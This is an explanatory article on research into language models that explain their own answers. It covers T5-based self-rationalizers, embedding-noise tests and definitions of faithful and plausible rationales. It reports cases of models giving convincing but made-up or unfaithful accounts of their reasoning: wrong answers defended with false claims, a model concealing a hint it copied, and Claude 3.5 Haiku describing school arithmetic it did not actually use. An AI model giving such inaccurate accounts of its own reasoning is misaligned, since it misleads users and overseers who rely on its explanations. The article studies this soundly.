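# Plausible explanations for wrong predictions under input perturbation

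## Models that explain their own answers

Some language models answer a question and write an explanation for their answer. When researchers add random noise to the question, such a model may choose a wrong answer and write a plausible explanation for it. Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022) reported this in *REV* while testing a way to score machine-written explanations. The finding bears on how strongly a good explanation indicates a correct answer.

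One test question reads, "What is likely to happen if you're doing housework all day?" The choices are "boredom", "tiredness", "get tired", "backache" and "get a clean house". The dataset counts only "get tired" as correct, which is a little unfair because "tiredness" is also a choice. The model chose "get tired" on the clean question. Under moderate noise it switched to "backache", wrote that "Backache is a condition of being tired", and added that a day of housework tends to tire people. Under heavier noise it chose "boredom", explaining that people get bored easily when they are bored. A hurried reader might accept the explanation for "backache". The explanation for "boredom" is circular, though it is still grammatical and about boredom.

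A model's answer is its *label*, the answer the dataset counts as correct is the *gold label*, and a written reason for an answer is a *rationale*. *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales* (Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith, 2020) uses the term *self-rationalizing model* for a single model that outputs both a label and a rationale for an input. The alternative is a pipeline of two separately trained models, where the first writes a rationale and the second reads it and picks a label.

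### Training one model to answer and explain

The self-rationalizing models in these experiments are versions of T5, a language model that Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer*. T5 takes text as input and produces text as output, whatever the task. Raffel and colleagues first trained it on a large body of web text with 15% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) hidden, so that it learned to fill the gaps. Fine-tuning then continues the training on examples of one particular task. To fine-tune T5 to judge film reviews, a researcher supplies the review as input and the word "negative" or "positive" as the target. The model can still produce other words, and Raffel and colleagues decided in advance to count any such output as wrong, though they never saw one.

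Since the target is just text, it can include a reason as well as an answer. In *WT5?!* (short for "Why, T5?"), Narang, Roberts and colleagues (2020) put the word "explain" before the input and added the reason to the target. For a review that complains about the acting, the target "negative" became "negative explanation: the acting was terrible". They needed no new component or change to the training procedure. The same model could also learn from examples without explanations if they left out "explain" and kept the short target. Wiegreffe and colleagues adopted this format.

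T5 produces the whole string one token at a time. Write x for the input and y₁, y₂, … for the output tokens. The probability of an output is then a product of one factor per token:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

Fine-tuning adjusts the network to make each token of the human-written target more probable, given the input and the correct tokens before it. At test time there is no target, so the model repeatedly chooses the most probable next token, given the input and the tokens it has already produced, until it produces an end marker. A model that writes its label first has therefore been trained to write rationales only after gold labels, but at test time it has to write one after whatever label it has just produced.

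Researchers can choose the order of the label and rationale. For example, one of the datasets described below includes the question "While eating a hamburger with friends, what are people trying to do?", with the choices "have fun", "tasty", and "indigestion". The same human-written reason can go before or after the answer.

| Output order | Target text | What each part can depend on |
|---|---|---|
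| Label-first | have fun explanation: usually a hamburger with friends indicates a good time | label on the question; rationale on the question and the label |
| Rationale-first | usually a hamburger with friends indicates a good time answer: have fun | rationale on the question; label on the question and the rationale |

The text of the rationale can affect the label only in the rationale-first order, and even then the model may not use it. Narang et al. and Wiegreffe et al. trained their self-rationalizing models label-first, while Chen et al. trained T5 in both orders.

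Chen and colleagues chose labels differently in the two models they compared. They let the label-first model write its label freely. For the rationale-first model, they computed the probability of each candidate choice after the rationale and took the most probable one. They say this method can improve accuracy but weakens the link between rationale and label. A difference between the two models may therefore come from the order of label and rationale, the method of choosing the label, or both.

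### The human-written rationales

The hamburger question comes from *CommonsenseQA* (2018), a set of 12,247 multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. The best model its creators tried reached 55.9% accuracy, dozens of points below people. For *Explain Yourself! Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning* (2019), Rajani, McCann and colleagues paid crowd workers to explain the answers, and named the result CoS-E (Common Sense Explanations). Each worker saw the question, the choices and the correct answer, and had to say why that answer was the most appropriate. An early version has three choices per question and a later one has five.

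Some of the explanations in CoS-E are poor. Only one worker explained each question, and automatic checks caught only the most obvious failures, such as explanations under four words. For the question "What do you fill with ink to print?", with the answer "printer", the recorded explanation is "health complications". When Narang and colleagues showed raters 100 of the human-written explanations, they judged that 16 supported the answer. A model that imitates CoS-E well will therefore sometimes write nonsense, with or without noise.

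In 2021 Aggarwal, Mandowara and colleagues released ECQA, a more careful set of explanations for 10,962 of the same questions, in *Explanations for CommonsenseQA*. Their annotators also saw the correct answer, but had to argue against the wrong choices as well as for the right one. For a question about where a frisbee in play is likely to be, the correct answer is "air". The CoS-E explanation is "A frisbee floats on air." The ECQA explanation is that a frisbee is a disc made to skim through the air, that it can be outside or in a park at any time, and that the remaining options are possible only after play. ECQA explanations average 49.5 words, compared with 6.8 in CoS-E.

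Chen and colleagues ran their noise test on ECQA, and the output reflects the dataset's style. Several of the ECQA rationales they print begin by defining the correct choice ("Monarchy is a form of government…"). The output "Backache is a condition of being tired" defines a wrong choice in the same way.

The other main task is natural language inference. The model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis (entailment), rules it out (contradiction), or does neither (neutral). The standard collection, SNLI, has about 570,000 pairs. As *NILE* (2020) describes, its premises came from image captions, and crowd workers wrote one hypothesis to fit each label. Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018), in *e-SNLI*, added explanations. Their workers saw the pair and its label, highlighted the words that mattered, and wrote a reason using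 them. These three examples come from their dataset, in shortened form:

- Entailment: a man leans over a pickup truck, so a man is touching a truck. Leaning over it implies touching it.
- Contradiction: an adult holds a stick, and the hypothesis has the adult walking away empty-handed. The worker wrote "Holds a stick implies using hands so it is not empty-handed."
- Neutral: a woman stands behind a child on a swing, and the hypothesis says that a mother is playing with her daughter. The child need not be a daughter, nor the woman a mother.

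These explanations tend to reveal the label. Camburu and colleagues trained a network to predict the label from the explanation alone, and it was right 96.83% of the time.

They also found a case where a model gave a plausible explanation for an ordinary mistake, made without any noise. Their label-first model, an older design with a separate part for each output, had to judge whether some people were posing for a picture. It missed that they were facing the camera and answered "neutral" instead of "entailment". Its explanation supported that answer and was, in the researchers' view, otherwise correct.

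In CoS-E, ECQA and e-SNLI, the people who wrote the rationales already knew the right answer and were asked to justify it. A model fine-tuned on any of these datasets sees thousands of examples of how to defend a gold label, but none in which a writer reaches a wrong answer, notices, and says so.

### Noise on word embeddings

A neural network computes with numbers, so T5 first replaces each token with an *embedding*, which is a vector (a list of numbers) of fixed length. In the version of T5 with 220 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), each embedding has 768 entries. Words with similar meanings tend to have similar embeddings, so we can describe one word as being near another.

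*Embedding noise* shifts these vectors at random. Cheng, Tu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Robust Neural Machine Translation*, wrote the operation as

E[x′ᵢ] = E[xᵢ] + ε, with ε drawn from N(0, σ²I).

Here E[xᵢ] is the embedding of the i-th word, and ε adds a random number to each entry of the embedding, drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance σ². At σ² = 0 the input is clean. At σ² = 20 each entry typically moves by about 4.5 (√20), and the whole 768-entry embedding moves by about 124 (√(768 × 20)) in a random direction.

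How much a given amount of noise disrupts a model depends on how far apart its embeddings were before the noise was added, so noise levels do not carry over from one model to another. Cheng and colleagues set their noise parameter to 0.01 in a translation system of a different design, while Wiegreffe and colleagues raised σ² in steps of 5 up to 35. Cheng and colleagues added noise during training to make their system more robust, whereas Wiegreffe and colleagues and Chen and colleagues added it only at test time, to models trained on clean text.

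Where the noise is added also matters. T5 has an encoder, which reads the input, and a decoder, which writes the output. Wiegreffe and colleagues added noise to the embeddings that enter the encoder. The decoder still receives its own earlier tokens without noise, so a model that writes the label first generates its rationale from a noisy question and a noise-free label.

Editing words is a different kind of *input perturbation*, the general term for any deliberate change to what a model receives. Cheng and colleagues also replaced one word in each test sentence with a synonym, and 69.74% of the translations changed. A person can read an edited sentence and judge whether the right answer is still the same, but can't do this with a shifted embedding, which will hardly ever match the embedding of a real word. With shifted embeddings, the experimenter keeps using the answer to the original question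 as the gold label. This becomes slightly artificial at high noise levels, since the model may be receiving very little of that question.

Cheng and colleagues thought of noise as a stand-in for word changes, which are too numerous to list. *Small Data, Big Noise* (2026) found that most edits to whole words stayed close to the clean sentence in the embedding space. Many edits to single characters, such as a deleted letter, broke a token into unfamiliar pieces and landed far outside the region that training had covered. Mild noise therefore probably imitates a swapped word fairly well but a typing error poorly. Wiegreffe and colleagues left edits to the input words for future work.

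### Why researchers disturb the input

These models make many mistakes even without added noise. The self-rationalizing T5 that Wiegreffe and colleagues trained answered 55.61% of the five-choice CoS-E questions correctly. But natural mistakes fall mostly on hard or badly written questions, and there is no correct attempt by the same model to compare them with. With noise, the experimenter can take a question that the model answers correctly, increase σ² until the label changes, and compare the two rationales, while the network and the original wording stay the same.

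Wiegreffe and colleagues also used noise to test whether a model's label and rationale change together. If both remain stable or both degrade at a given noise level, the processes that produce them are plausibly connected inside the model. If only one degrades, the connection cannot be strong. In their T5 models, labels and rationales degraded at about the same noise levels.

This kind of connection between label and rationale does not prevent errors like the backache answer. In that case the rationale changed along with the label, as one would expect of two closely linked outputs, so the reader got a wrong answer with a plausible explanation supporting it.

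### Fine-tuned explainers and chain-of-thought models

The T5 models in these studies are small by present standards, with 220 million to 11 billion parameters. They learned to explain by imitating short human rationales, usually for one type of question and mostly with the label before the explanation.

Chain-of-thought prompting, which appeared in 2022, requires no fine-tuning on rationales. The user puts a few worked examples in the prompt, with the intermediate steps written out, and a large model then writes its own steps before its answer. Chen and colleagues included two models prompted this way in their study, GPT-3 and the 137-billion-parameter LaMDA, which answered 77% and 59% of the commonsense questions correctly. The leading models of 2025 and 2026 write much longer reasoning without any worked examples. Their developers train them largely by reinforcement learning that rewards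 correct final answers, and the reasoning may include several candidate answers, some of which are dropped before the final one.

Results from fine-tuned T5 therefore need some care when applied to current models. The rationale-first experiments are the closer comparison for a chain of thought, which comes before the answer and can change it. The label-first experiments are closer to a user getting an answer from a current chatbot and then asking it why. Adding noise to embeddings also requires access to the model's internals, and most commercial systems accept only text or images, so researchers who want to perturb a question in those systems have to change its wording.

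## Supporting, true, plausible and faithful: four properties of a rationale

The rationale for "backache" supports a wrong answer, and a hurried reader might accept it. We can't tell from either fact whether it describes how the model arrived at that answer. People mean several different things when they call an explanation good, and a rationale can be good in some of these senses but not others.

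### The four definitions

A rationale *supports* a label if it gives someone who knows the question a reason to expect that label, whether or not the label is right. Chen and colleagues gave crowd workers a slightly weaker criterion, which counted an explanation as supporting if it described something related to the answer. They warned the workers that the answer might be wrong and told them to ignore logical and grammatical mistakes. The circular rationale for "boredom" would probably meet this criterion.

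A rationale is *true* if its statements are true. For the "backache" rationale, this depends on facts about backache and housework. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that REV, their score for rationales, does not check facts.

The other two properties come from *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020). An explanation is *plausible* to the extent that it convinces people, and *faithful* to the extent that it accurately reflects the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg complained that researchers often conflated the two or did not say which one they were measuring. In their example, a judge sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. If the explanation is convincing but unfaithful, the judge may act on reasons that had nothing to do with the prediction.

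Plausibility depends on the reader. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Plausible to Actionable* that a medical explanation full of technical terms may convince a layperson while a doctor spots the flawed reasoning. They define a plausible explanation as one that is convincing or close to human reasoning. Researchers often measure plausibility by comparing the model's text with a human-written explanation, but this works badly for wrong answers. The human explanation supports the gold label, so a persuasive rationale for another label will not resemble it. Researchers have to ask readers instead whether such a rationale is plausible.

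Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, give a more exact definition of faithfulness. A faithful explanation is a simplified causal account of the computation behind an output. It identifies the causes that mattered and correctly describes how they relate, but it need not mention every internal step. They list four conditions:

- Causal relevance: the stated steps affect the conclusion. If a step can be swapped for its opposite and the answer stays the same, the step was irrelevant.
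- Causal dependence: the conclusion really comes from the stated reasons, and not from an undisclosed motive.
- Completeness: the explanation discloses every critical cause.
- Soundness: the reasoning meets the normal standards, such as logical correctness.

Barez and colleagues call these conditions jointly necessary, but they also say that soundness is not a strict requirement, because a model can reason incorrectly. Soundness has to be optional for wrong answers, because otherwise no rationale could faithfully report a mistake.

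Jacovi and Goldberg argue that faithfulness comes in degrees. Every explanation simplifies, so a critic can always find an input on which it departs from what the model did. They suggest asking how faithful explanations are for a particular model and task, or for a particular group of inputs. A model's rationales could be fairly faithful on clean questions and much less so on noisy ones.

The table applies the four properties to five examples. The entries under "Plausible?" are guesses about a general reader.

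| Task and label | Rationale | Label correct? | Supports the label? | True? | Plausible? | Faithful? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where are you normally when you take a bath? "Hotel room" | People stay in hotel rooms, and normally bathe there | No | Yes | Only the first half | Unlikely | Unknown |
| Where is there likely to be more than one desk drawer? "Desk" | Desk drawers hold office supplies, and an office is likely to have several | No | No | Yes | Not as a reason for "desk" | Unknown |
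| A woman is in the park, so a person is in the park. "Entailment" | A woman is a person | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unknown |
| Men stand in a street facing the camera. Are they posing? "Neutral" | Being in the street doesn't mean they are posing | No | Yes | Yes | Fairly | Possibly |
| What is 36 + 59? "95" | Add the digits in each column and carry the one | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

### Support without truth, and truth without support

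The "hotel room" answer came from Chen and colleagues' label-first model, on a question without noise. The gold label is evidently different. A scoring model chose the gold label when given only the question, but not when the rationale was added.

The second sentence of the rationale reads "Bathing is normally done in hotel rooms." If that were true, "hotel room" would be the right answer, so the rationale supports it very strongly, but only through this false statement. Without that sentence, the reader learns only that people stay in hotel rooms. The rationale for "backache" also depends on a false statement, that backache is a condition of being tired. The remaining sentence, that a day of housework is likely to make you tired, is true and supports the gold label, "get tired".

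In the desk-drawer example, both sentences are true, but they point to an office, and the model had already answered "desk". The scoring model found the gold label only when given the rationale, so the explanation was apparently better than the answer. Label-first models therefore do not always defend the label they have just written. The rationale-first model also produced a true but useless rationale. Asked where to find popcorn in a public place, it wrote "Popcorn can be found in a public place" and answered "movie theater".

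Chen and colleagues also produced mismatches on purpose. They took 250 gold labels and, for each, pulled a sentence containing the label from a collection of general facts. For a question about how a dog is likely to communicate with another dog, the answer is "bark", and the sentence they found was "Bark is covering", which is about trees. Sentences like this got an average REV of 0.26, compared with 1.14 for the human-written rationales. The average is still above zero, perhaps because some of the sentences happened to help, or because naming the label slightly raises the score.

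### One rationale for two opposite labels

Camburu and colleagues noticed that the same explanation can correctly argue for different labels. Take the premise "A woman is in the park". If the hypothesis is "A person is in the park", the label is entailment. If the hypothesis is "There is no person in the park", the label is contradiction. The explanation "A woman is a person" is right both times. (Wiegreffe and colleagues cite this example as "A woman is not a person", which must be a slip, since the added "not" makes the sentence false and spoils the example.)

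So a rationale supports a label together with the question, not by itself. A writer can put more of the question into the rationale. For example, as Camburu and colleagues show, an explanation stating that the park cannot be empty of people if a woman is there reveals the label to someone who has seen neither sentence of the pair. Most explanations in their dataset reveal the label this way, but those in CoS-E often do not. Wiegreffe and colleagues trained one model to pick the answer from the human rationale and the choices alone, and another that also had the question. On the five-choice version of CoS-E, the first was right 68.63% of the time and the second 80.84%.

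This matters for the noise experiments because the model writes its rationale from the noisy question, while readers and scoring models judge it against the original. A rationale that seems not to fit the original question may still fit the noisy one.

### Faithful rationales for wrong answers

A model that reaches a wrong answer through bad reasoning, and reports that reasoning accurately, has given a faithful rationale. Herrewijnen and colleagues make this point, which also follows from Jacovi and Goldberg's guidelines. Jacovi and Goldberg argued that researchers need to explain a model's incorrect predictions as much as its correct ones, and so should not use gold labels to test faithfulness. A gold label shows what the model should have concluded, but not why it concluded something else. Wiegreffe and colleagues' rationale quality score uses gold labels, so it cannot measure faithfulness.

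A confirmed example is harder to find. The best candidate is Camburu and colleagues' question about posing for a picture, which their label-first model wrongly answered "neutral". The model's rationale was that men can be "in the middle of a street" without posing. Camburu and colleagues concluded that the network had missed the phrase "facing the camera" in the premise. If they are right, the rationale is faithful and also useful, since it could show a developer what went wrong.

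But their evidence that the network missed the phrase is that the rationale leaves it out. This assumes that the rationale is faithful, which is the point in question. Another of their models, which generated its rationale before its label, also predicted "neutral", but its rationale included the fact that the men were facing the camera and treated it as too little to show they were posing. The label-first model may have used the phrase in the same way and left it out of its explanation.

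The network may also have relied mostly on the wording of the hypothesis. Some words are much more common in hypotheses with a particular label, and when Camburu and colleagues trained a network on hypotheses alone, it labelled 66 of the first 100 test pairs correctly. If a shortcut like this produced the answer "neutral", the explanation's remark about men in the street was not the reason for it. Deleting "facing the camera" from the premise would help test whether the network missed the phrase. If it did, the probabilities of the three labels should barely change.

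Correct answers can come with unfaithful rationales. Barez and colleagues describe a model that wrote that a triangle's hypotenuse was 16, when it should be 13, but then added 13 to the other sides to get the perimeter. The correct total cannot have come from the written calculation.

Researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from Anthropic, adds 36 and 59. Part of the computation worked like a lookup table for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the method taught in school, with a carried digit, and left out the lookup. Its explanation is true as a lesson in arithmetic but inaccurate as a report of what the model did. Truth and faithfulness are easy to separate when a rationale is about backache or hotel rooms, because it makes no claim about the model. A sentence like "I carried the one" does make such a claim, so being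 true and being faithful are nearly the same for it.

### Two ways to judge a label that noise has changed

In the housework example, only the noise varied, so the noise explains why the model changed its answer from "get tired" to "backache". The rationales for "backache" and "boredom" don't mention anything wrong with the question. Whether this makes them unfaithful depends on what a rationale is supposed to explain.

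If the rationale has to explain why the model gave this label to the original question, the noise is a critical cause, and completeness requires the rationale to disclose it. Every rationale for a label that noise has changed is then unfaithful, whatever else it contains. Barez and colleagues give a comparable example, in which a maths prompt includes a wrong total as a hint and the model copies the total without mentioning the hint.

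This verdict needs very little evidence. The experimenter runs the question with and without the noise, then checks that the label changes and that the rationale does not mention the noise. For T5, which always picks the most probable next token, one pair of runs is enough. A chatbot that samples its words at random can give different answers to identical prompts, so the experimenter would have to repeat both runs many times.

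The verdict is the same for every such rationale, so we cannot use it to distinguish an accurate account of the model's computation from an invented one. The comparison with the hint is also a bit unfair, because a hint is text that the model receives and could quote, whereas T5 receives only the shifted embeddings, with no record of their original values. The rationales T5 learned from also justify answers to readable questions. A model trained on noisy inputs might learn to report that a question looked damaged, but these models had no such training.

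Suppose a rationale has to explain only how the model got from the input it received, noise included, to its label. A student who misreads an exam question and honestly explains her answer to the question she thought she saw has not made anything up. Perhaps the noisy embeddings still carried some information about tiredness, the model connected tiredness with backache, and the rationale describes that connection. The rationale would then be a faithful account of a bad inference. But the output would look the same if the noise had made "backache" the most probable word for no reason a person would recognise, and the model had then generated text to fit it.

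To tell these possibilities apart, an experimenter would have to keep the noise fixed and change the words. She could replace the embedding of "housework" with that of "reading" and add the same noise. If the model still answers "backache", "housework" probably had little to do with its choice. If the label changes, she has learned less, because language models can be very sensitive to small edits. Herrewijnen and colleagues mention that removing a comma can be enough to change the output. She would also need to replace other words and check that "housework" matters more than most.

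She could also look for a representation of tiredness inside the network, suppress it just before the model writes its label, and see whether the label changes. With a rationale-first model, she can more easily replace a sentence of the rationale with its opposite and let the model choose a label again.

Wiegreffe and colleagues described the association between labels and rationales in T5 as necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness. A model that invents a justification for whatever label it has just written could pass their noise test, because its rationales would stop supporting the gold label when it stopped predicting that label.

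Inconsistent explanations don't necessarily show that a model's rationales are unfaithful when its input is perturbed. Jacovi and Goldberg found that many tests of faithfulness assume that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. Under this assumption, different explanations for similar inputs and outputs are a sign of unfaithfulness. The housework example appears to fail this test. The model answered "backache" at σ² = 15, with the rationale about tiredness, and again at σ² = 25, where it defined backache as "being unable to move backwards or forwards in a straight line", which it seems to have got from the word "back". But the two inputs are similar only to a person looking at the original words. The model received two differently shifted sets of vectors and may have computed different things from them.

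### What "making up" an explanation denies

Wiegreffe and colleagues quote a warning from Narang and colleagues that their model might "just make up a reasonable-sounding explanation" instead of accurately describing what caused its prediction. An explanation made up in this sense is unfaithful, but it may still be plausible because it sounds reasonable. It may also support the label and be true, like the account of carrying a digit in 36 + 59.

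A reader can tell from the question and the rationale whether the rationale is fluent and supports the label, but cannot see the computation that produced the label. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful, because if they understood the model they would not need the explanation.

Usefulness is also a poor test of faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that explains each answer by highlighting parts of the input. It highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation when the answer is wrong. Users would trust the better-looking explanations and make better decisions, even though the highlights don't show how the model reached its answers.

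There is some reason to doubt that a model's rationales are faithful even before testing them. Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that a language model writes its explanation by the same process as its answer, without access to information about how it produced that answer, and that real introspection is therefore unlikely. But a reader cannot tell from the text whether a rationale is faithful or made up. Chen and colleagues wrote that their model can "make up reasonable-sounding rationales" for wrong predictions. They measured whether the rationales supported the wrong labels. If a faithful rationale has to mention the noise, these were made up. If it only has to describe what the model did with the noisy input, their experiment does not show whether they were.

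## What Narang et al. and Wiegreffe et al. showed

The warning about made-up explanations comes from the conclusion of *WT5?!*, where Narang and colleagues wrote that their method improves interpretability only on the surface. They did not perturb inputs or test whether the model makes up its explanations. Wiegreffe and colleagues designed two tests to investigate this warning, including the noise test.

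### How raters judged WT5's explanations

Narang and colleagues trained two sizes of WT5, their version of T5 that explains its answers. One had 220 million parameters and the other about 11 billion. They trained each model until it began to overfit, meaning that it kept improving on the training examples but got worse on new ones. They then kept the saved copy with the highest label accuracy, without considering the quality of its explanations.

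Besides e-SNLI and CoS-E, Narang et al. used a set of film reviews and MultiRC, a dataset in which the model reads a passage and a question and judges whether a proposed answer is true. For the film reviews and MultiRC, the model explains its label by copying phrases from the text.

Automatic scores for free text are unreliable, so Narang et al. hired raters on Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. They took 100 examples from each dataset and had five people rate each one. Raters saw the input, the model's predicted label and the explanation, and said whether the explanation supported the label. An explanation passed if most of the five approved it. Every batch of ten included a question with a known answer, and if a rater got it wrong, the researchers threw out the batch and had it rated again. Raters also judged the human-written explanations in each dataset.

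| Dataset | Labels WT5-11B got right | WT5-11B explanations approved | Human-written explanations approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 92.3% | 90 of 100 | 78 of 100 |
| CoS-E | 82.7% | 30 of 100 | 16 of 100 |
| Film reviews | 99.0% | 94 of 100 | 99 of 100 |
| MultiRC | 86.6 (F1, a related score) | 50 of 100 | 51 of 100 |

The larger model's explanations beat the human-written ones by 12 points on e-SNLI and 14 points on CoS-E. With 100 examples in each group, the standard error of each gap is 5 or 6 points, so the gaps are probably real, but their exact size is uncertain.

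Narang and colleagues concluded that WT5-11B explains its answers at a human or superhuman level. This is generous for CoS-E, where raters rejected 70 of the model's 100 explanations. The human explanations there were also very weak, which Narang and colleagues thought probably explained why the model scored higher.

Narang et al. found another sign of the same problem when they wrote some CoS-E explanations themselves and compared them with the dataset's using BLEU, which measures overlap in words and phrases. Their explanations scored 0.51 out of 100, while WT5-11B's scored 5.17. They took this to mean that the model had learned quirks of the dataset.

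The most useful figure would be how often raters approved the explanation of a wrong label. Some of the predicted labels must have been wrong, but the published scores don't separate them from the right ones. At 92.3% accuracy, about eight of 100 e-SNLI labels would be wrong. Raters rejected ten explanations, which could include the explanations of all the wrong labels or of none. On CoS-E, about 17 labels would be wrong and raters approved 30 explanations, so again the approved explanations could all belong to right answers.

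The wording of the forms would complicate such a count. The e-SNLI form asked whether the explanation explained "the relationship between the two sentences". A rater who noticed a wrong label might have answered "no" for that reason, even if the explanation supported the label well.

### Learning to explain from 100 examples

Narang and colleagues also deleted most of the explanations from the training data while keeping all the labels. On CoS-E, label accuracy and BLEU stayed roughly constant as the number of explanations fell to 100, about 1% of the training set. They read the resulting explanations and found them as good as those from the model trained on the full set.

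That standard was low, since raters had approved only 30 of 100 explanations from the full model. The crowd workers did not rate the version trained on 100 explanations. On e-SNLI, where the human explanations are better, BLEU fell gradually, but WT5-11B trained on 100 explanations still beat the previous best system, which had used the full set.

WT5-11B needed many more explained examples to learn to explain its predictions by copying phrases from the input. With 1,000 explained film reviews, it chose reasonable passages, but with 100, its score for choosing them was close to zero. On MultiRC, it needed about 10,000 explained examples.

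Narang et al. also had WT5-11B explain its answers on datasets where it had seen labels but no explanations. After training on the explanations in e-SNLI, it explained its labels on MNLI, which contains the same kind of sentence pairs drawn from a wider range of texts. Raters approved 82% of these explanations. In one pair, someone gives instructions to pilots, and the hypothesis says the instructions covered how to engage. The model answered "neutral" and wrote that the instructions could be about anything.

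Moving from e-SNLI to CoS-E was harder because the tasks differ. The researchers had to make the inputs look alike by calling a CoS-E question a "premise" and adding a list of choices to the e-SNLI examples. The model then explained most of its CoS-E answers. The researchers printed four of the better results. In one, the model explains the answer "balloon" by saying that a balloon is a toy filled with helium, which fits the question well. In another, it explains why someone would get a bass fiddle at a "music store" with "A bass fiddle is an instrument", so the reader has to supply most of the argument.

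WT5-11B had therefore learned a way of writing explanations that it could attach to another task's labels. This makes the warning in the conclusion more credible, because explaining an answer seems to be at least partly a separate skill from choosing one.

### Measuring whether a rationale helps

Wiegreffe and colleagues supported the warning by arguing that a very large network trained both to label and to imitate human rationales might learn to do both well without using the same information for each. Its rationales would then be of little use for explaining its labels. The researchers looked for signs of this separation in T5-Base, which has 220 million parameters. That is about a fiftieth as many as the model whose explanations the crowd workers rated, and T5-Base makes far more mistakes on CoS-E.

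To see how noise affects rationales, they needed a score for rationale quality. They used *simulatability*, which measures how much an explanation helps someone else predict the answer. In older studies, that someone was a person who guessed the answer with and without the explanation. Wiegreffe and colleagues replaced the person with two more fine-tuned T5 models. One picks a label from the question alone, and the other from the question and a rationale. Their measure of rationale quality (RQ) is the difference between the two:

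RQ = acc(question + rationale) − acc(question)

Here acc is the percentage of answers that match the gold label. RQ is positive when the rationales help a reader find the gold label and negative when they lead the reader away from it.

Automatic scoring let the researchers evaluate more than 250,000 examples. As a check, one researcher judged 60 by hand and agreed with the automatic score 82.5% of the time.

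On the five-choice version of CoS-E, the model that saw only the question was right 61.75% of the time, and the model that also saw the human-written rationale was right 80.84%. The difference, 19.09, is the RQ of the human rationales. WT5's raters had approved only 16 of 100 human explanations from CoS-E, so a rationale can evidently help a model pick the right answer even if people don't find it an adequate explanation. A rationale that only mentions the right choice might do this.

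Without added noise, rationales from the self-rationalizing model had an RQ of −6.06, meaning that the scoring model did worse with them than a model that had no rationale. On e-SNLI, also without noise, human rationales had an RQ of 7.77 and the model's had −0.86.

Wiegreffe and colleagues used these figures to compare the self-rationalizing model with a pipeline, which writes the rationale first and then uses a separate model to predict the label. The pipeline's rationales scored even lower, at −12.77 on five-choice CoS-E and −1.63 on e-SNLI. They concluded that rationales are better when a model generates them conditioned on a label.

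Wrong labels probably account for much of the negative score. The scoring model is 55.69% accurate (61.75 − 6.06) when given the self-rationalizing model's rationales, close to the 55.61% accuracy of the self-rationalizing model's own labels. On e-SNLI, the two accuracies are 90.09% and 90.81%.

One would expect this if the scoring model usually predicted whichever label the rationale supported. It was trained on human rationales, which were written to defend gold labels, so following the rationale would usually have led to the correct label in training. Similar totals do not prove this, since the two models could have answered different questions correctly. But the RQ of −6.06 is consistent with a self-rationalizing model whose rationales for wrong answers are convincing enough to mislead another model.

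### Robustness equivalence

In the noise test, Wiegreffe and colleagues looked for *robustness equivalence*, meaning that labels and rationales break down at the same noise level. Only the self-rationalizing model received the noisy question, while the scoring models received the original question and the generated rationale.

At each noise level, Wiegreffe et al. counted the labels that had changed from the model's original predictions, measured its accuracy, and calculated RQ for the rationales. The label and the rationale can each be stable or unstable, which gives four possible outcomes. The two outcomes where only one is stable count against a strong connection between them.

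They applied this scheme to averages over a whole dataset. On the three-choice version of CoS-E, accuracy fell most between σ² = 15 and σ² = 20, and RQ reached its lowest point at σ² = 20. They concluded that labels and rationales were both stable up to 15 and both unstable from 20 upwards. They drew similar conclusions for five-choice CoS-E and e-SNLI, although the e-SNLI labels remained stable at higher σ² and changed mostly between 15 and 30.

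At high noise, accuracy fell to zero, well below the 33% that random guessing would give. The model often failed to write "explanation:", which separates the label from the rationale. Without it, Wiegreffe and colleagues couldn't tell which part was the label, so they marked the answer wrong. Many of the "unstable" labels at high noise are therefore outputs with no clear label.

RQ also rose again after its lowest point, although the rationales kept getting worse. Wiegreffe and colleagues suggested that once a rationale becomes complete nonsense, the scoring model ignores it and answers from the question alone, which moves RQ back towards zero. They therefore counted every rationale beyond the lowest point as unstable, whatever its score.

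Even if we accept their reading of the curves, the test is weak, because noise that makes a question unreadable will ruin any output that depends on the question. Two separate T5 models, one trained to write labels and the other to write rationales, would share no computation, but they would probably still fail at similar noise levels because both would start from the same pretrained embeddings. Wiegreffe and colleagues had trained such models for other comparisons, but they report no noise test on them.

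The order of the output may also make the label and the rationale fail together. T5 generates each token based on the earlier ones, so a garbled label can disrupt the rationale that follows. This link would tell us little about whether the rationale describes how the model chose its label.

### What the noisy outputs look like

Wiegreffe and colleagues print the outputs for four questions at every noise level. The table gives two of these questions, one about eating a hamburger with friends and one about where a man who wants air conditioning while watching the game is likely to have it installed.

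| σ² | Hamburger (correct answer: "have fun") | Air conditioning (correct answer: "house") |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 5 | "have fun", because "having fun is the only thing that people are trying to do" | "house", because "a house is the only place that would have air conditioning" |
| 10 | "have fun", because "eating a hamburger with friends is fun" | The same as at 0 |
| 15 | "have fun", with a slightly longer version of the first reason | "house", with almost the same reason |
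| 20 | Pieces of the question, then "a hamburger is a hamburger" | "movie theatre", because "movie theatre is the only option that is not a movie", then "911 911 911" |
| 25 | A broken phrase and a row of quotation marks | The word "explain" several times, then "movie theatre" |
| 30 | "a indigestion" over and over | "house of" over and over |
| 35 | A row of quotation marks | "house of", then "office" over and over |

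In the hamburger example, the label stays correct up to σ² = 15 and the rationale still supports it, although the wording changes. At 20, both fail. Some outputs at 20 and above also contain the markers that stood for hidden words when T5 learned to fill gaps in web text. Heavy noise may have pushed the model back towards that task.

The hamburger model's output changes from a correct answer with a passable reason to text with no recognisable answer. The model never gives a wrong answer with a usable reason.

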